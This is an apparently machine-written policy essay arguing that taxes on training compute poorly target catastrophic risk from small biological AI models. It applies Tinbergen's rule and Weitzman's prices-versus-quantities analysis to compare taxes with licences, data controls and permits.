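# Why taxes may be the wrong instrument for low-compute catastrophic AI risk

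## Low-compute catastrophic risk and how a compute tax treats it

Low-compute catastrophic risk is the possibility that an AI model trained with little computing power will help someone cause deaths on a very large scale. The concern centres on biology, where researchers train specialised models on genetic sequences and protein structures. Some writers on AI policy have proposed taxing developers according to the computing power they use, partly to discourage the most dangerous work. Such a tax falls heavily on the largest models and hardly at all on the specialised ones. Governments worried about the specialised models would need a different tax or another kind of rule, such as a licence, a control on training data or a liability law.

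### Training compute and biological models

To train a model, a computer adjusts the numbers inside it, called parameters, until the model performs well on a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Multiplying two decimal numbers, for example, is one FLOP. A single Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take one A100 roughly 2.6 million weeks.

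General-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, handle many kinds of task. A narrow model serves one field, and a biological model is a narrow model trained mainly on biological data. These categories sometimes overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts some biological models as general-purpose because scientists can adapt them to many tasks within biology. According to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), protein models such as ESM3 fall into a resulting gap in European law because they have broad uses but do not work in human language. These biological models are still narrow compared with a chatbot.

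A low-compute model is one whose training compute lies far below the thresholds at which laws on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, begin to apply. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP, with a lower line of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequences. (Some writers use the term differently: *Small models, big threats* (2026) applies "low-compute" to models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which is a measure of how easily a model runs on cheap hardware.)

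Even the lower American threshold was well above the compute used to train some popular tools. Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, calculated that RoseTTAFold, a widely used model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took at most 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP to train. Its developers used eight chips for four weeks, which would have cost about $10,000 at 2023 prices.

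Moulange and colleagues gave two general reasons why a model this cheap could contribute to a catastrophe. Accurate predictions reduce the laboratory work that a biological project needs, whether its goal is a vaccine or a weapon, and models that propose new designs could let a malicious user try to make something more harmful than anything found in nature. They expected the danger to come first from skilled and well-funded groups, such as state weapons programmes, and knew of no public case of anyone using such a tool to make a weapon.

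Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that researchers have since used the biological models Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the resulting viruses proved viable in the laboratory. No published study has yet designed a new human pathogen with AI and confirmed it experimentally. Physical work also remains a barrier. In a randomised study of 153 novices that Chan and colleagues describe, those with access to general-purpose models from mid-2025 did not complete a set of laboratory tasks significantly more often than those without it, though according to a later analysis such trials understate the risk. The probability of a catastrophe by this route is therefore very uncertain, and so is the size of any tax meant to reflect the danger.

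### Corrective taxes and the alternatives to them

An external cost is a cost that an activity imposes on people who neither agreed to bear it nor are compensated for it. A factory that pollutes a river imposes one on the towns downstream. A corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges the factory an amount equal to the damage, which gives its owners a reason to cut any pollution that does more harm than it earns them in profit. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists correction as one of three purposes for taxing AI, along with redistribution and paying for regulators.

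The harm a biological model could cause is an external cost, though it comes through a third person, the attacker, and may never happen. The tax therefore has to reflect the expected cost, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a hypothetical model added a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage, the expected external cost and the corrective tax would both be $1 million.

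Much of the current argument about taxing AI concerns aims other than preventing catastrophe. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) lists raising revenue, making data centres pay for the burdens they place on communities, discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, and checking corporate power. ITIF, a Washington think tank, opposes a compute tax in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), arguing that AI is unlikely to erode the tax base or cause mass unemployment. A compute tax might achieve all of these aims without making a catastrophe less likely.

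Economists call a tax a price instrument because it sets an activity's price and lets people decide how much of it to do. A quantity instrument limits how much of the activity may take place, and the limit can be zero. Three alternatives to a tax recur in proposals for biological models.

A licence is permission that a developer or user must obtain before training, releasing or using a model. The licensing authority can refuse it or attach conditions such as safety tests and secure storage.

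A data access control is a rule about who may obtain a hazardous dataset and under what conditions. It applies one step earlier than most licences, because a developer who cannot get the data cannot train on them.

Liability is a duty to pay for harm one has caused, and strict liability applies even to those who were careful. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a developer who is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay the damages for a disaster.

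### Why compute became the favoured tax base

A corrective tax needs a base that officials can measure and that rises with the harm. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) names the FLOP each company uses as one candidate, along with electricity and carbon emissions. The practical case for compute rests largely on comparisons like the one in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which rates compute, data, algorithms and talent on four properties and gives only compute a high score on all four. Large training runs are detectable because they occupy thousands of chips in buildings that draw a lot of power. A chip's owner can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published dataset. Officials can count chips and operations. The chip supply is also concentrated, with the Taiwanese company TSMC making the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines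 that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

The second part of the case is the link between compute and capability. For general-purpose models, researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, a measure of its errors. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and more capable models can do more damage if misused. Heim and Koessler add that a rule based on training compute is hard to evade, since a developer who cuts compute to avoid it usually ends up with a weaker model. Developers can also estimate a model's training compute before training starts.

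The same two writers are cautious about relying on the FLOP count. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, and the errors accumulate. They would therefore use compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and would generally not use it to decide which safety measures a developer must take. A compute tax relies more heavily on the FLOP count, because the count directly determines the bill and no later examination corrects it.

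An early version of the idea appeared in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's 2023 post *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*. The post responded to Brian Slesinsky's suggestion of a small tax on each request that a program sends to a language model, to discourage people from leaving AI systems running unattended. Mowshowitz objected that the tax would fall on use, where each extra request carries little risk, and not on training. It might even make matters worse, because a fixed charge per request gives developers a reason to build the most powerful model they can, so that each request is worth the tax. Enforcement also looked hopeless, because people can run models on their own computers and some countries would decline to collect the tax.

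The post's alternative was a tax on training runs that would rise in "super-linear fashion" with model size, compute and data, so doubling a run would more than double the tax. It would encourage "less dangerous smaller models" for everyday work and discourage the very large runs that Mowshowitz considered most dangerous. Training runs are easier to find than individual uses, and an inspector who finds a model in use can check whether anyone paid the tax on it. On this view, even evasion would do some good, because developers would avoid the tax in ways the public would probably prefer.

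That last argument depends on smaller models being safer. This is a reasonable assumption for the systems the post discussed, general-purpose models so capable that people might lose control of them. It is much weaker for a model trained on pathogen data, because compute may be only loosely related to danger in biology. A developer who switches from a large general-purpose model to a small biological one pays less tax and may add more risk. The practical advantages of taxing compute also shrink, because eight chips running for four weeks do not need a data centre that anyone could spot from its power supply, and a tax office would mostly have to rely on what laboratories chose to declare. One reader commented on the post that liability law was more likely than tax law to reduce the risks.

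### The arithmetic

Suppose a government charges $1 for every 10^18 FLOP of training compute. The developer of a frontier model trained with 10^26 FLOP would owe $100 million. The tax would be $100,000 at 10^23 FLOP, the threshold at which the American order would have required developers to report a biological model, and $1,000 at 10^21 FLOP. The table compares this hypothetical tax with two hypothetical variants.

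| Training compute | $1 per 10^18 FLOP | $10 per 10^18 FLOP | Super-linear tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 10^23 FLOP | $100,000 | $1 million | about $3,200 |
| 10^21 FLOP | $1,000 | $10,000 | about $3 |

The tax on RoseTTAFold would be at most $370 at the basic rate, less than 4 per cent of what its training would have cost in 2023. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, on an optimistic assumption about chip rental, so a $100 million tax on the frontier model would more than double the cost of its compute.

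Suppose the 10^23 model is the biological one from the earlier example, with an expected external cost of $1 million. The basic rate collects a tenth of that. To collect all of it, the government must raise the rate tenfold. The developer of the 10^26 model then owes $1 billion, and the developer of a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 would owe $5 billion. If $100 million was the right charge for the 10^26 model, the new tax on it is $900 million too high and will deter some training whose benefits exceed its full costs, including the risks.

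Changing the rate doesn't solve the problem, because with a fixed price per FLOP, the ratio between two bills always equals the ratio between the two amounts of compute, here a thousand to one. Both bills can be right only if the larger model is a thousand times as dangerous. Carbon taxes avoid this problem because the damage from carbon is roughly proportional to the amount emitted. A reader replying to *Data Taxation*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum to tax training data, notes that a thousand motorists do a thousand times the harm of one and pay a thousand times the tax. But the first company to train a new generation of model, the reader argues, adds more risk than the companies that follow with something similar.

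The super-linear design does worse because it charges small models even less. In the table's last column, the bill rises with compute to the power of 1.5, with the rate set so that the frontier model still owes $100 million. The 10^23 model's bill drops to about $3,200, and a steeper schedule with the same frontier bill would push it closer to zero.

A government could instead charge more per FLOP for smaller runs, but it would then be taxing every model of that size, and most have nothing to do with pathogens. There are also many such models. Epoch AI warns that the true number of published models around 10^23 FLOP could easily be four times its projections, which cover only notable ones.

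A compute tax could reduce part of the biological risk by slowing the development of general-purpose AI agents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these agents can now operate specialised biological tools on a user's behalf, which lets people with less skill use those tools. But the developer of a biological model would still pay almost no tax on it, and most such models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

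A compute tax could be adjusted for low-compute risk by basing the rate on the kind of model as well as its size, for example with a much higher charge for models trained on pathogen data. But an official who can tell which models belong in the higher-rate category already knows enough to require a licence for them or to restrict their training data. This leaves open whether the right response to low-compute risk is a better tax or a different instrument.

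## How many instruments are needed, and when a price beats a limit

A government that wants to reduce the danger from both frontier models and narrow biological models has two aims, but a compute tax gives it only one rate to adjust. In the early 1950s the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen worked out how many policy tools a government needs for a given number of aims, which helps show whether a compute tax is enough by itself. In 1974 the American economist Martin Weitzman worked out when setting a price works better than setting a limit, which helps show what kind of instrument should be added to the tax.

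### Two targets and one tax rate

Economists usually take a government's policies as known and calculate their effects on things like employment and prices. In *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, Tinbergen (1952) instead took the outcomes the government wants, its targets, as known and solved for the settings of its instruments, such as tax rates, that would achieve them. Whether a solution exists depends on the number of equations and the number of unknowns. This result is known as Tinbergen's rule, which holds that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has independent targets to reach.

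A small example with invented numbers shows why. Let F stand for frontier risk and N for narrow-model risk, each on a scale where the present level is 100. Let t be the compute tax rate in dollars per 10^18 FLOP, and suppose that:

F = 100 − 40t

N = 100 − 0.04t

The tax has a thousand times less effect on narrow-model risk because the tax on a biological model trained with 10^23 FLOP is a thousandth of the tax on a frontier model trained with 10^26. How closely danger follows compute within biology is a separate, empirical question. To lower both risks to 60, the government would need a rate of $1 under the first equation and $1,000 under the second. At $1, narrow-model risk falls only to 99.96. At $1,000, the frontier developer would owe $100 billion for one training run, and frontier training would have stopped long before the rate got that high.

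The same problem arises with almost any numbers. Suppose each unit of tax lowers frontier risk by a and narrow-model risk by b, the present levels of the two risks are F₀ and N₀, and the targets are F* and N*. A single rate can reach both targets only if (F₀ − F*)/a equals (N₀ − N*)/b, which would be a coincidence. Tinbergen called a policy inconsistent when no setting of the instruments reaches all its targets, and indeterminate when more than one does. If the tax leads developers to switch from large general-purpose models to small biological ones, b might even be negative, so that each increase in the rate lowers frontier risk but raises narrow-model risk.

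The rule assumes that the government wants to hit each target exactly. If it would accept both risks at 60 or lower, a tax rate of $1,000 would be enough, but it would end frontier training. A single tax can reduce both risks if it is high enough (and b is positive), but it destroys a great deal of useful work, and that loss is the reason to add a second instrument.

Now add a second instrument, s, aimed at models trained on pathogen data. Suppose each unit of s lowers narrow-model risk by 40 points and frontier risk by 1, because a few frontier developers use such data too:

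F = 100 − 40t − s

N = 100 − 0.04t − 40s

Both risks reach 60 when t is about 0.975 and s about 0.999. The second instrument has to be independent of the first, meaning it must affect the two risks in a different proportion than the first does. A tax on data-centre electricity would probably fail this test, since it would fall on much the same training runs as the compute tax. If it lowered the two risks by 20 and 0.02 points, half as much as the compute tax does, the government could adjust both tax rates and still not reach both targets.

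The algebra is the same whatever s represents. It could be the strictness of a licence or of a data access control, or the rate of a category tax on models trained on pathogen data. A single tax law with two rates counts as two instruments, so Tinbergen's rule is a sound objection to relying on a compute tax alone, but not to using taxes.

Having enough instruments doesn't guarantee that officials will use them well. Mundell (1962), in *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy*, pointed out that Tinbergen's rule concerns whether a solution exists, and that a government adjusting its policies step by step may still move away from that solution. His example was a country with a fixed exchange rate, two targets (full employment without inflation, and a balance of payments with the rest of the world) and two instruments (the interest rate and the government's budget). Suppose the country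 has full employment but a payments deficit. If the government raises taxes to close the deficit, spending falls and unemployment may rise. If the central bank then cuts interest rates to protect jobs, investors move money abroad, and the deficit ends up larger than at the start. Each further round makes matters worse. If the central bank instead uses the interest rate to correct the payments deficit, and the government uses its budget to maintain full employment, the deficit shrinks with each round.

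Mundell advised pairing each policy with the target it influences most, judged by comparing the ratio of its effects on the two targets with the same ratio for the other policy. In the AI example, suppose one agency sets the compute tax according to frontier risk and another sets s according to the risk from narrow biological models. The first chooses a rate of 1, the second responds with 0.999, and the first lowers its rate to 0.975, at which point both targets are nearly met. If the agencies swapped targets, the compute tax would have to rise to $1,000 to control the risk from biological models. The other agency would then see frontier risk far below its target and have to subsidise biological models to bring it back up. On these numbers, a government with a compute tax should use it for frontier models and give biological models a separate instrument.

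### Weitzman's formula

Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) is about the choice of that instrument. Weitzman thought that most economists had a vague preference for prices and most other people for direct limits, and that economic theory gave little support to either. If the regulator knows all the costs and benefits, the two instruments produce the same result. A regulator who knows that the best outcome is 30 units of clean air can order 30 units or announce the price at which producers will choose to supply 30. The results differ only when the regulator is unsure of the costs.

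Weitzman measured the quantity of something good, such as clean air, so for biological models q is the number of hazardous models that developers hold back in a year. The benefit, B, is the expected harm that holding them back prevents, and the cost, C, is the profit and scientific value given up. A tax on releases works as a price on q, because a developer saves the tax on every model it holds back.

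The regulator's best plan is the amount q̂ at which the estimated benefit of holding back one more model, B′, equals the estimated cost of doing so, C′. Let x be the difference between the actual amount and the plan. Near the plan, Weitzman approximated the true marginal cost and marginal benefit with straight lines:

marginal cost = C′ + α + C″x

marginal benefit = B′ + β + B″x

C″ is the slope of marginal cost, which is positive because developers give up their least valuable models first. B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative when each additional model held back prevents less harm than the one before. α and β are the errors in the regulator's estimates of cost and benefit. Both average zero, and Weitzman first assumed that they are unrelated. σ² is the variance of the cost error, the average of α squared.

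Under a limit, developers hold back q̂ models whatever their costs turn out to be, so x is zero. Under a price, the regulator sets the price at C′. Developers know their own costs and hold models back until marginal cost equals the price, which gives x = −α/C″. If costs are higher than the regulator expected, developers hold back fewer models.

The gain or loss to society from this adjustment is the extra benefit minus the extra cost, which comes to (β − α)x + ½(B″ − C″)x². On average, −αx equals σ²/C″ and x² equals σ²/C″², while βx averages zero because the two errors are unrelated. Adding these up gives the advantage of a price over a limit, which Weitzman wrote as Δ:

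Δ = σ²/C″ + σ²(B″ − C″)/(2C″²) = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²)

The price is better than the limit when Δ is positive and worse when it is negative. The sign of Δ depends only on which of the two slopes is steeper.

If σ² = 1 and C″ = 1, and costs are equally likely to be one unit above or below the estimate, a price leads developers to hold back one model fewer or one model more than planned. This flexibility is worth 0.5 on average, because they hold back fewer models when doing so is expensive and more when it is cheap. But missing the plan also causes a loss that depends on B″. If B″ = −4, the loss averages 2, so Δ = −1.5 and the limit is better. If B″ = −0.5, the loss averages 0.25, so Δ = 0.25 and the price is better.

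Weitzman noticed that the formula treats prices and limits asymmetrically. The disadvantage of a price grows without bound as the marginal benefit curve gets steeper or the marginal cost curve gets flatter, but its advantage can do so only if both slopes shrink towards zero together, with the cost slope remaining larger. Planners who don't know the slopes may therefore prefer limits to protect against very bad mistakes. He gave the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price per flight would get the flights made at the lowest cost, but too few aircraft might turn up, which would be a disaster.

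### Steep and flat harm in biology

The choice between a price and a limit then depends on how expected harm grows as developers release more hazardous models. Suppose first that each model independently has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a catastrophe. The first release adds one in a million to the total probability. The thousandth adds 99.9 per cent as much, because there is a small chance that an earlier model has already caused the catastrophe. Marginal harm is almost constant, so B″ is close to zero and Δ is close to σ²/(2C″), which is always positive. A price is therefore better in this case, and the regulator has no reason to care exactly how many models are released, provided that each developer pays for the risk it adds.

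Harm could also rise steeply. An attacker might need several tools together, such as one to design a genome and another to predict how the virus would spread, so that releasing the last tool adds far more risk than releasing the first. Or a health system might be able to contain one engineered outbreak but not three at once. Weitzman wrote that "it doesn't pay to 'fool around' with prices" when the curve is this steep. His examples included the amount of pollution that just makes a river unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's attack.

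The independent-risk picture seems to fit a field in which many laboratories publish modest variations on existing models, but it fits less well if the danger comes from a few models with a new ability. Neither picture provides measurements of the slope, and uncertainty about slopes itself matters.

In a footnote, Weitzman extended the formula to a regulator who is unsure how strongly developers will respond to a price. The slope B″ in the numerator is then multiplied by 1 + δ², where δ² measures that uncertainty. In the example with B″ = −0.5, the price loses its advantage once δ² reaches 1. If marginal harm is flat, δ² makes no difference because B″ is zero.

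Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, considers a regulator who cannot assign probabilities to the possible costs. Weitzman needed those probabilities to calculate σ². Hill instead takes a set of probability distributions that the evidence does not rule out, finds each policy's highest expected total cost across the set, and chooses the policy for which it is lowest. If the set contains only one distribution, the result is the same as Weitzman's. If the regulator knows only which cost curves are possible, not how likely each one is, the best limit always does at least as well as the best tax, and it does strictly better when the slope of marginal cost is unknown.

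Hill applies this to climate policy, where economists have mostly preferred a carbon tax, and argues that the UN climate panel's latest assessment gives little more than upper and lower bounds on marginal costs. We surely know no more about what society would lose by holding back pathogen models. But the conclusion depends on judging policies by their worst case, which not everyone accepts. Hill's proof also assumes that marginal damage changes with the level of emissions, so it doesn't cover the flat case, in which each of a thousand models adds the same risk.

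The number of developers matters as well. A single tax lets laboratories sort themselves: those with the most valuable projects pay and go ahead, and the others stop. A regulator who gives each laboratory a fixed limit gets no such sorting. Their errors also partly cancel out under a tax, since some laboratories release more than expected and others less. Weitzman showed that with n similar producers whose costs are unrelated, the harmful term in the formula shrinks by a factor of n:

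Δ = σ²B″/(2nC″²) + σ²/(2C″)

With B″ = −4, the price's advantage over the limit is −1.5 for a single producer and 0.3 for ten, so the price is better with ten. The sign changes at four producers. If the producers' costs move together, because they all rely on the same technique or funding, the errors don't cancel. With a correlation of 0.5 between their costs, the limit is better however many producers there are.

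A regulator can also get the benefit of sorting from a limit, by fixing the total number of releases and letting laboratories trade permits. Weitzman credited this idea to the economist John Dales. Ten unrelated producers with tradable permits behave like one large producer, and the comparison with a tax again depends only on the slopes. With B″ = −4, permits would beat the tax by 0.15. Having many developers is therefore a reason to prefer a tax to individual limits, but preferring a tax to tradable permits also requires marginal harm to be fairly flat.

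### A rate nobody can calculate

In the flat case, the regulator should charge each model for the expected harm it adds, which came to $1 million in the earlier example of a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion disaster. But nobody knows the probability that precisely. If experts can say only that it lies between one in ten million and one in ten thousand, the charge could be anything from $100,000 to $100 million.

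| Chance that the model leads to a $1 trillion disaster | Corrective tax |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million |

A government that licensed the models instead of taxing them would still need to estimate the chance of the disaster. To decide whether to approve a model that would bring society $5 million in benefits, officials would have to judge whether that chance is above or below one in 200,000, and the experts' range includes both possibilities. Weitzman made the general point that the right price is as hard to name as the right quantity, because both require the same information. Licensing officials can order tests of a particular model before they decide, which may narrow the range, but a tax office could order the same tests and base the rate on the results.

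The formula for Δ leads to the same conclusion, because β, the error in estimated benefit, drops out of it however large it is. Developers respond to their own costs and to the price, so if the regulator has misjudged the harm, they hold back the wrong number of models under either instrument, and the expected loss is the same. Adar and Griffin (1976), in *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments*, likewise found that some kinds of uncertainty can affect the choice of instrument while others should not.

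Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, defend taxes more strongly. They argue that limits are better than taxes in Weitzman's steep case only because he allowed the regulator a single fixed tax rate. If the rate can rise with the harm, so that the total bill always equals the expected harm, a tax is better than a limit even when the harm is uncertain. Weitzman had admitted that there was no deep reason to rule out such schedules. He excluded them because single prices and simple limits are familiar and easy to understand.

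In his notation, a tax schedule equal to expected harm outperforms a limit by σ²/(2(C″ − B″)), which is never negative. The table compares this advantage with those in the other cases worked out here, with σ² and C″ set to 1. Each figure is an advantage over fixed individual limits, so a minus sign means the limits are better.

| Form of tax | Steep harm (B″ = −4) | Flatter harm (B″ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
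| One rate, one developer | −1.5 | 0.25 |
| One rate, ten developers with unrelated costs | 0.3 | 0.475 |
| Schedule equal to expected harm, one developer | 0.1 | 0.33 |

The schedule is hard to apply to biological models. If harm depends on how many models are in circulation, one laboratory's tax depends on what all the others release, which it may not know when it decides whether to release its own. Kaplow and Shavell add that a government could instead set a single rate and correct it after learning that it differs from the marginal harm. That works for a pollutant whose effects can be observed in hospitals and rivers, but a very unlikely catastrophe gives no such feedback. If the true chance per model were one in ten thousand, the top of the experts' range, a thousand releases would pass without a disaster about 90 per cent of the time. If it were one in ten million, they would almost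 always pass without one, so officials could hardly distinguish the two cases from the record.

Still, their argument does imply that officials should charge the average rate over the possible probabilities. If officials give equal weight to the four probabilities in the earlier table, the average charge is about $27.8 million, of which $25 million comes from the highest probability. If they cut that probability's weight from 25 per cent to 5 per cent and split the rest equally among the other three, the charge drops to about $8.5 million. The tax therefore depends mainly on how much weight officials give the highest probability. A licensing body that weighed expected costs and benefits would be just as sensitive to that weight.

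Even the lowest charge in the range would have been ten times the cost of training RoseTTAFold, which took about $10,000 worth of computing. A university group that gives its model away has no revenue to pay with, so it would treat a tax of $27.8 million as a ban. It might drop a model whose benefits to other people, such as new vaccines, exceed the expected harm. The government could correct for this by subsidising useful models, but the subsidy would be another instrument whose rate somebody has to estimate.

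### When the most valuable models are the most dangerous

Uncertainty about harm drops out of Weitzman's formula only if it is uncorrelated with uncertainty about cost. In biology there is good reason to expect the two to be correlated, because a model's ability to predict accurately how a mutation changes a virus makes it valuable to people designing vaccines and also dangerous in the hands of people designing weapons.

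Weitzman dealt with this in another footnote. Let κ be the covariance between the two errors, which is positive when models that cost more than expected to hold back also turn out to be more harmful than expected. The formula becomes:

Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + (σ² − 2κ)/(2C″)

A positive κ counts against the price, because developers facing a tax release the models that are worth a great deal to them, and with a positive κ those are the models the regulator would most like them to hold back. In the example with B″ = −0.5, where the price was ahead by 0.25, a covariance of 0.25 cancels the advantage and a covariance of 0.5 puts the price behind by 0.25. Even in the flat case, B″ = 0, the limit is better when κ exceeds half of σ², meaning that each extra dollar a model is worth comes, on average, with more than 50 cents of extra expected harm.

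Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, argued that environmental economists had neglected this effect for two decades. He found that, with plausible values, correlation can reverse the usual recommendation of a price and favour a limit. The opposite reversal seemed less likely. Berreby, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Prices versus Quantities Revisited*, studied two economies that emit a long-lasting pollutant such as carbon dioxide. In their model, lasting changes in the cost of cutting emissions shift the cost and damage curves together, and these joint shifts affect the ranking of taxes and permits as much as the ratio of the curves' slopes does.

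An invented example shows how badly a uniform tax can work. Suppose half of all biological models are ordinary, each worth $2 million to its developer, with an expected harm of $100,000. The other half are hazardous, each worth $10 million, with an expected harm of $20 million. If officials can't tell the two kinds apart, any tax between $2 million and $10 million drives out the ordinary models and leaves the hazardous ones in place. A tax above $10 million stops both kinds, so the best possible tax has the same effect as a ban.

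Officials who could tell ordinary models from hazardous ones would charge $100,000 for an ordinary model and $20 million for a hazardous one. Only the ordinary models would then be released, which is the ideal result. Officials could get the same result by licensing the ordinary models and refusing the hazardous ones. The choice between a tax and a license hardly matters here, because the result depends almost entirely on what officials know about each model.

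### All-or-nothing releases

Weitzman's formula describes small adjustments around a plan. He assumed that cost uncertainty was small enough for straight lines to be a good approximation near q̂. A factory can emit a little less smoke, but a single decision to post a model's parameters online has no slope to measure, because it releases the whole model. The laboratory also cannot take the model back.

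This doesn't by itself make a limit the better choice. If officials know a model's expected harm and only the laboratory knows what the model is worth, a tax equal to the harm leads the laboratory to the right decision, which is to release the model only if it is worth more than the harm. A licensing body would have to guess the model's worth. The total number of releases across hundreds of laboratories is also nearly continuous, so the formula becomes a reasonable guide again. Laboratories also have some choices short of full release, such as running the model on their own computers and screening its users.

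The problem is worse when the first release does most of the damage. Suppose three laboratories could each release a model with the same dangerous ability. The first release would cause $30 million in expected harm, and the other two would add nothing, because anyone who wanted the ability would already have it. If each model is worth $12 million to society, it is best to release all three, since their combined value of $36 million exceeds the harm. A tax equal to the added harm would prevent this. Whoever went first would owe $30 million for a model worth $12 million, so each laboratory would wait for another to pay. With a tax of $10 million per model instead, all three would release.

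Now suppose two of the models are worth only $5 million each. The three are worth $22 million together, less than the harm, so none should be released. With the $10 million tax, the laboratory with the $12 million model would pay and release it, and society would lose $18 million. Weitzman warned of such cases in the first footnote to his argument, where he noted that when costs and benefits don't have the usual curved shape, there may be no price that leads to the outcome the regulator wants. Officials setting a limit would also need to know what the models are worth, but they could at least rule out the worst result, in which society suffers all of the harm for a fraction of the benefit.

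A price is also difficult to apply in practice because someone must measure how much of the harmful activity each producer does. Weitzman observed that when such measurement is hard but a pass-or-fail test is easy, the price "may be greatly disadvantaged from the start". His example was open-pit mining, where inspectors can't record how much pollutant seeps into the ground but can easily see whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Officials dealing with biological models may be in a similar position. They can check whether a laboratory left a listed dataset out of its training or stored its model securely, but they can't measure the danger that remains.

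### Mixed schemes

A regulator can combine a price with a limit, as Roberts and Spence (1976) proposed in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*. Christiansen and Smith (2013) explain in *Emissions Taxes and Abatement Regulation under Uncertainty* that, under this scheme, the government issues a fixed number of tradable permits but keeps their price between a floor and a ceiling. With well-chosen bounds, the combination does better than either instrument alone.

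For biological models, the government might issue twenty permits a year to release a model trained on pathogen data, with a price floor of $1 million and a ceiling of $50 million. If demand were low, laboratories would still pay at least $1 million per permit for the risk they add. If holding models back proved far more expensive than expected, a laboratory could buy an extra permit for $50 million. The scheme works like a crude version of the rising tax schedule that Kaplow and Shavell recommend, with two price steps instead of a smooth curve. It becomes a simple tax when the floor and ceiling are equal, and a simple limit when they are far apart.

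The price ceiling is the questionable part when the harm is catastrophic. It allows extra models when developers value them most, which is dangerous if the most valuable models are also the most hazardous. A government worried about this would set the ceiling very high or omit it, leaving something close to a plain limit with a minimum fee.

*Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington, 2010) compares the Roberts and Spence scheme with a later one by Weitzman, in which each firm pays an ordinary corrective tax plus a penalty for departing from its assigned quantity target. It also analyses prices that rise in steps as a firm pollutes more, and finds that under some conditions the best number of steps is infinite, which amounts to a smoothly rising price. Rising prices make more use of what firms know about their own costs, but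 firms then face different prices at the margin, so the total reduction costs more than necessary.

A permit market needs enough traders, and perhaps only a handful of laboratories work with the most dangerous data. Christiansen and Smith study an emissions tax in an industry with too few firms for trading to work. Firms in their model must invest in cleaner equipment before they know what their product will sell for, and choose how much to produce afterwards. A single tax rate has to guide both decisions, so the government gets a more efficient result by adding either a rule that requires a particular technology or a subsidy for investing in it. The nearest equivalent for a biological model would be a tax on release combined with required safeguards, such as secure storage or the removal of certain data before training.

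Ambec and Coria (2011), in *Prices vs Quantities with Multiple Pollutants*, combine Weitzman's question with Tinbergen's by asking how to regulate two pollutants at once when only the firms know what it costs to reduce them. If reducing one pollutant makes it cheaper to reduce the other, a tax on one and a limit on the other is sometimes the best policy, even when the pollutants have identical costs and benefits. If reducing one makes it more expensive to reduce the other, this combination is always worse than two taxes or two limits.

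Frontier risk and narrow-model risk could fit either description. Secure computer systems and staff who screen dangerous requests might serve both a company's general-purpose models and its biological models, which would favour a compute tax on the first and a limit on the second. But a company that cuts back its frontier training may have researchers and chips to spare for biology, which would make holding back biological models more expensive. In that case, Ambec and Coria's result implies that the government should use the same type of instrument for both, such as a compute tax and a category tax.

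Regulators will also miss some of the risk, because some models are made abroad and some attackers will use general-purpose systems. *Prices versus quantities in the presence of a second, unpriced, externality* examines the case where a regulator controls one harmful good but not a partial substitute for it. A tax on the controlled good can be better than a limit, no matter how steeply harm rises, if demand for the uncontrolled good is very uncertain and buyers can switch between the two to a moderate degree. A limit pushes all unexpected demand to the substitute, whereas a tax lets regulated producers meet some of it. A country that capped its own biological models while foreign ones remained free to download might run into this problem.

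Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that the original rule still holds when countries set policy independently, if their uncertainties are unrelated. Each country should then compare the slopes of its own marginal benefit and marginal cost. For biological models, those uncertainties are probably related, because a discovery that makes the models more dangerous in one country does so everywhere.

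## What economic models of AI regulation find about taxes

In Weitzman's model, the regulator's errors about harm usually cause the same loss under a price as under a limit. More recent models of AI regulation add that developers and governments may disagree about the harm, and that either may learn more about it by trying the technology. Taxes work well in some of these models and badly in others, depending mostly on what each side knows or believes and on whether a release can be undone.

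### A developer who expects less harm than society does

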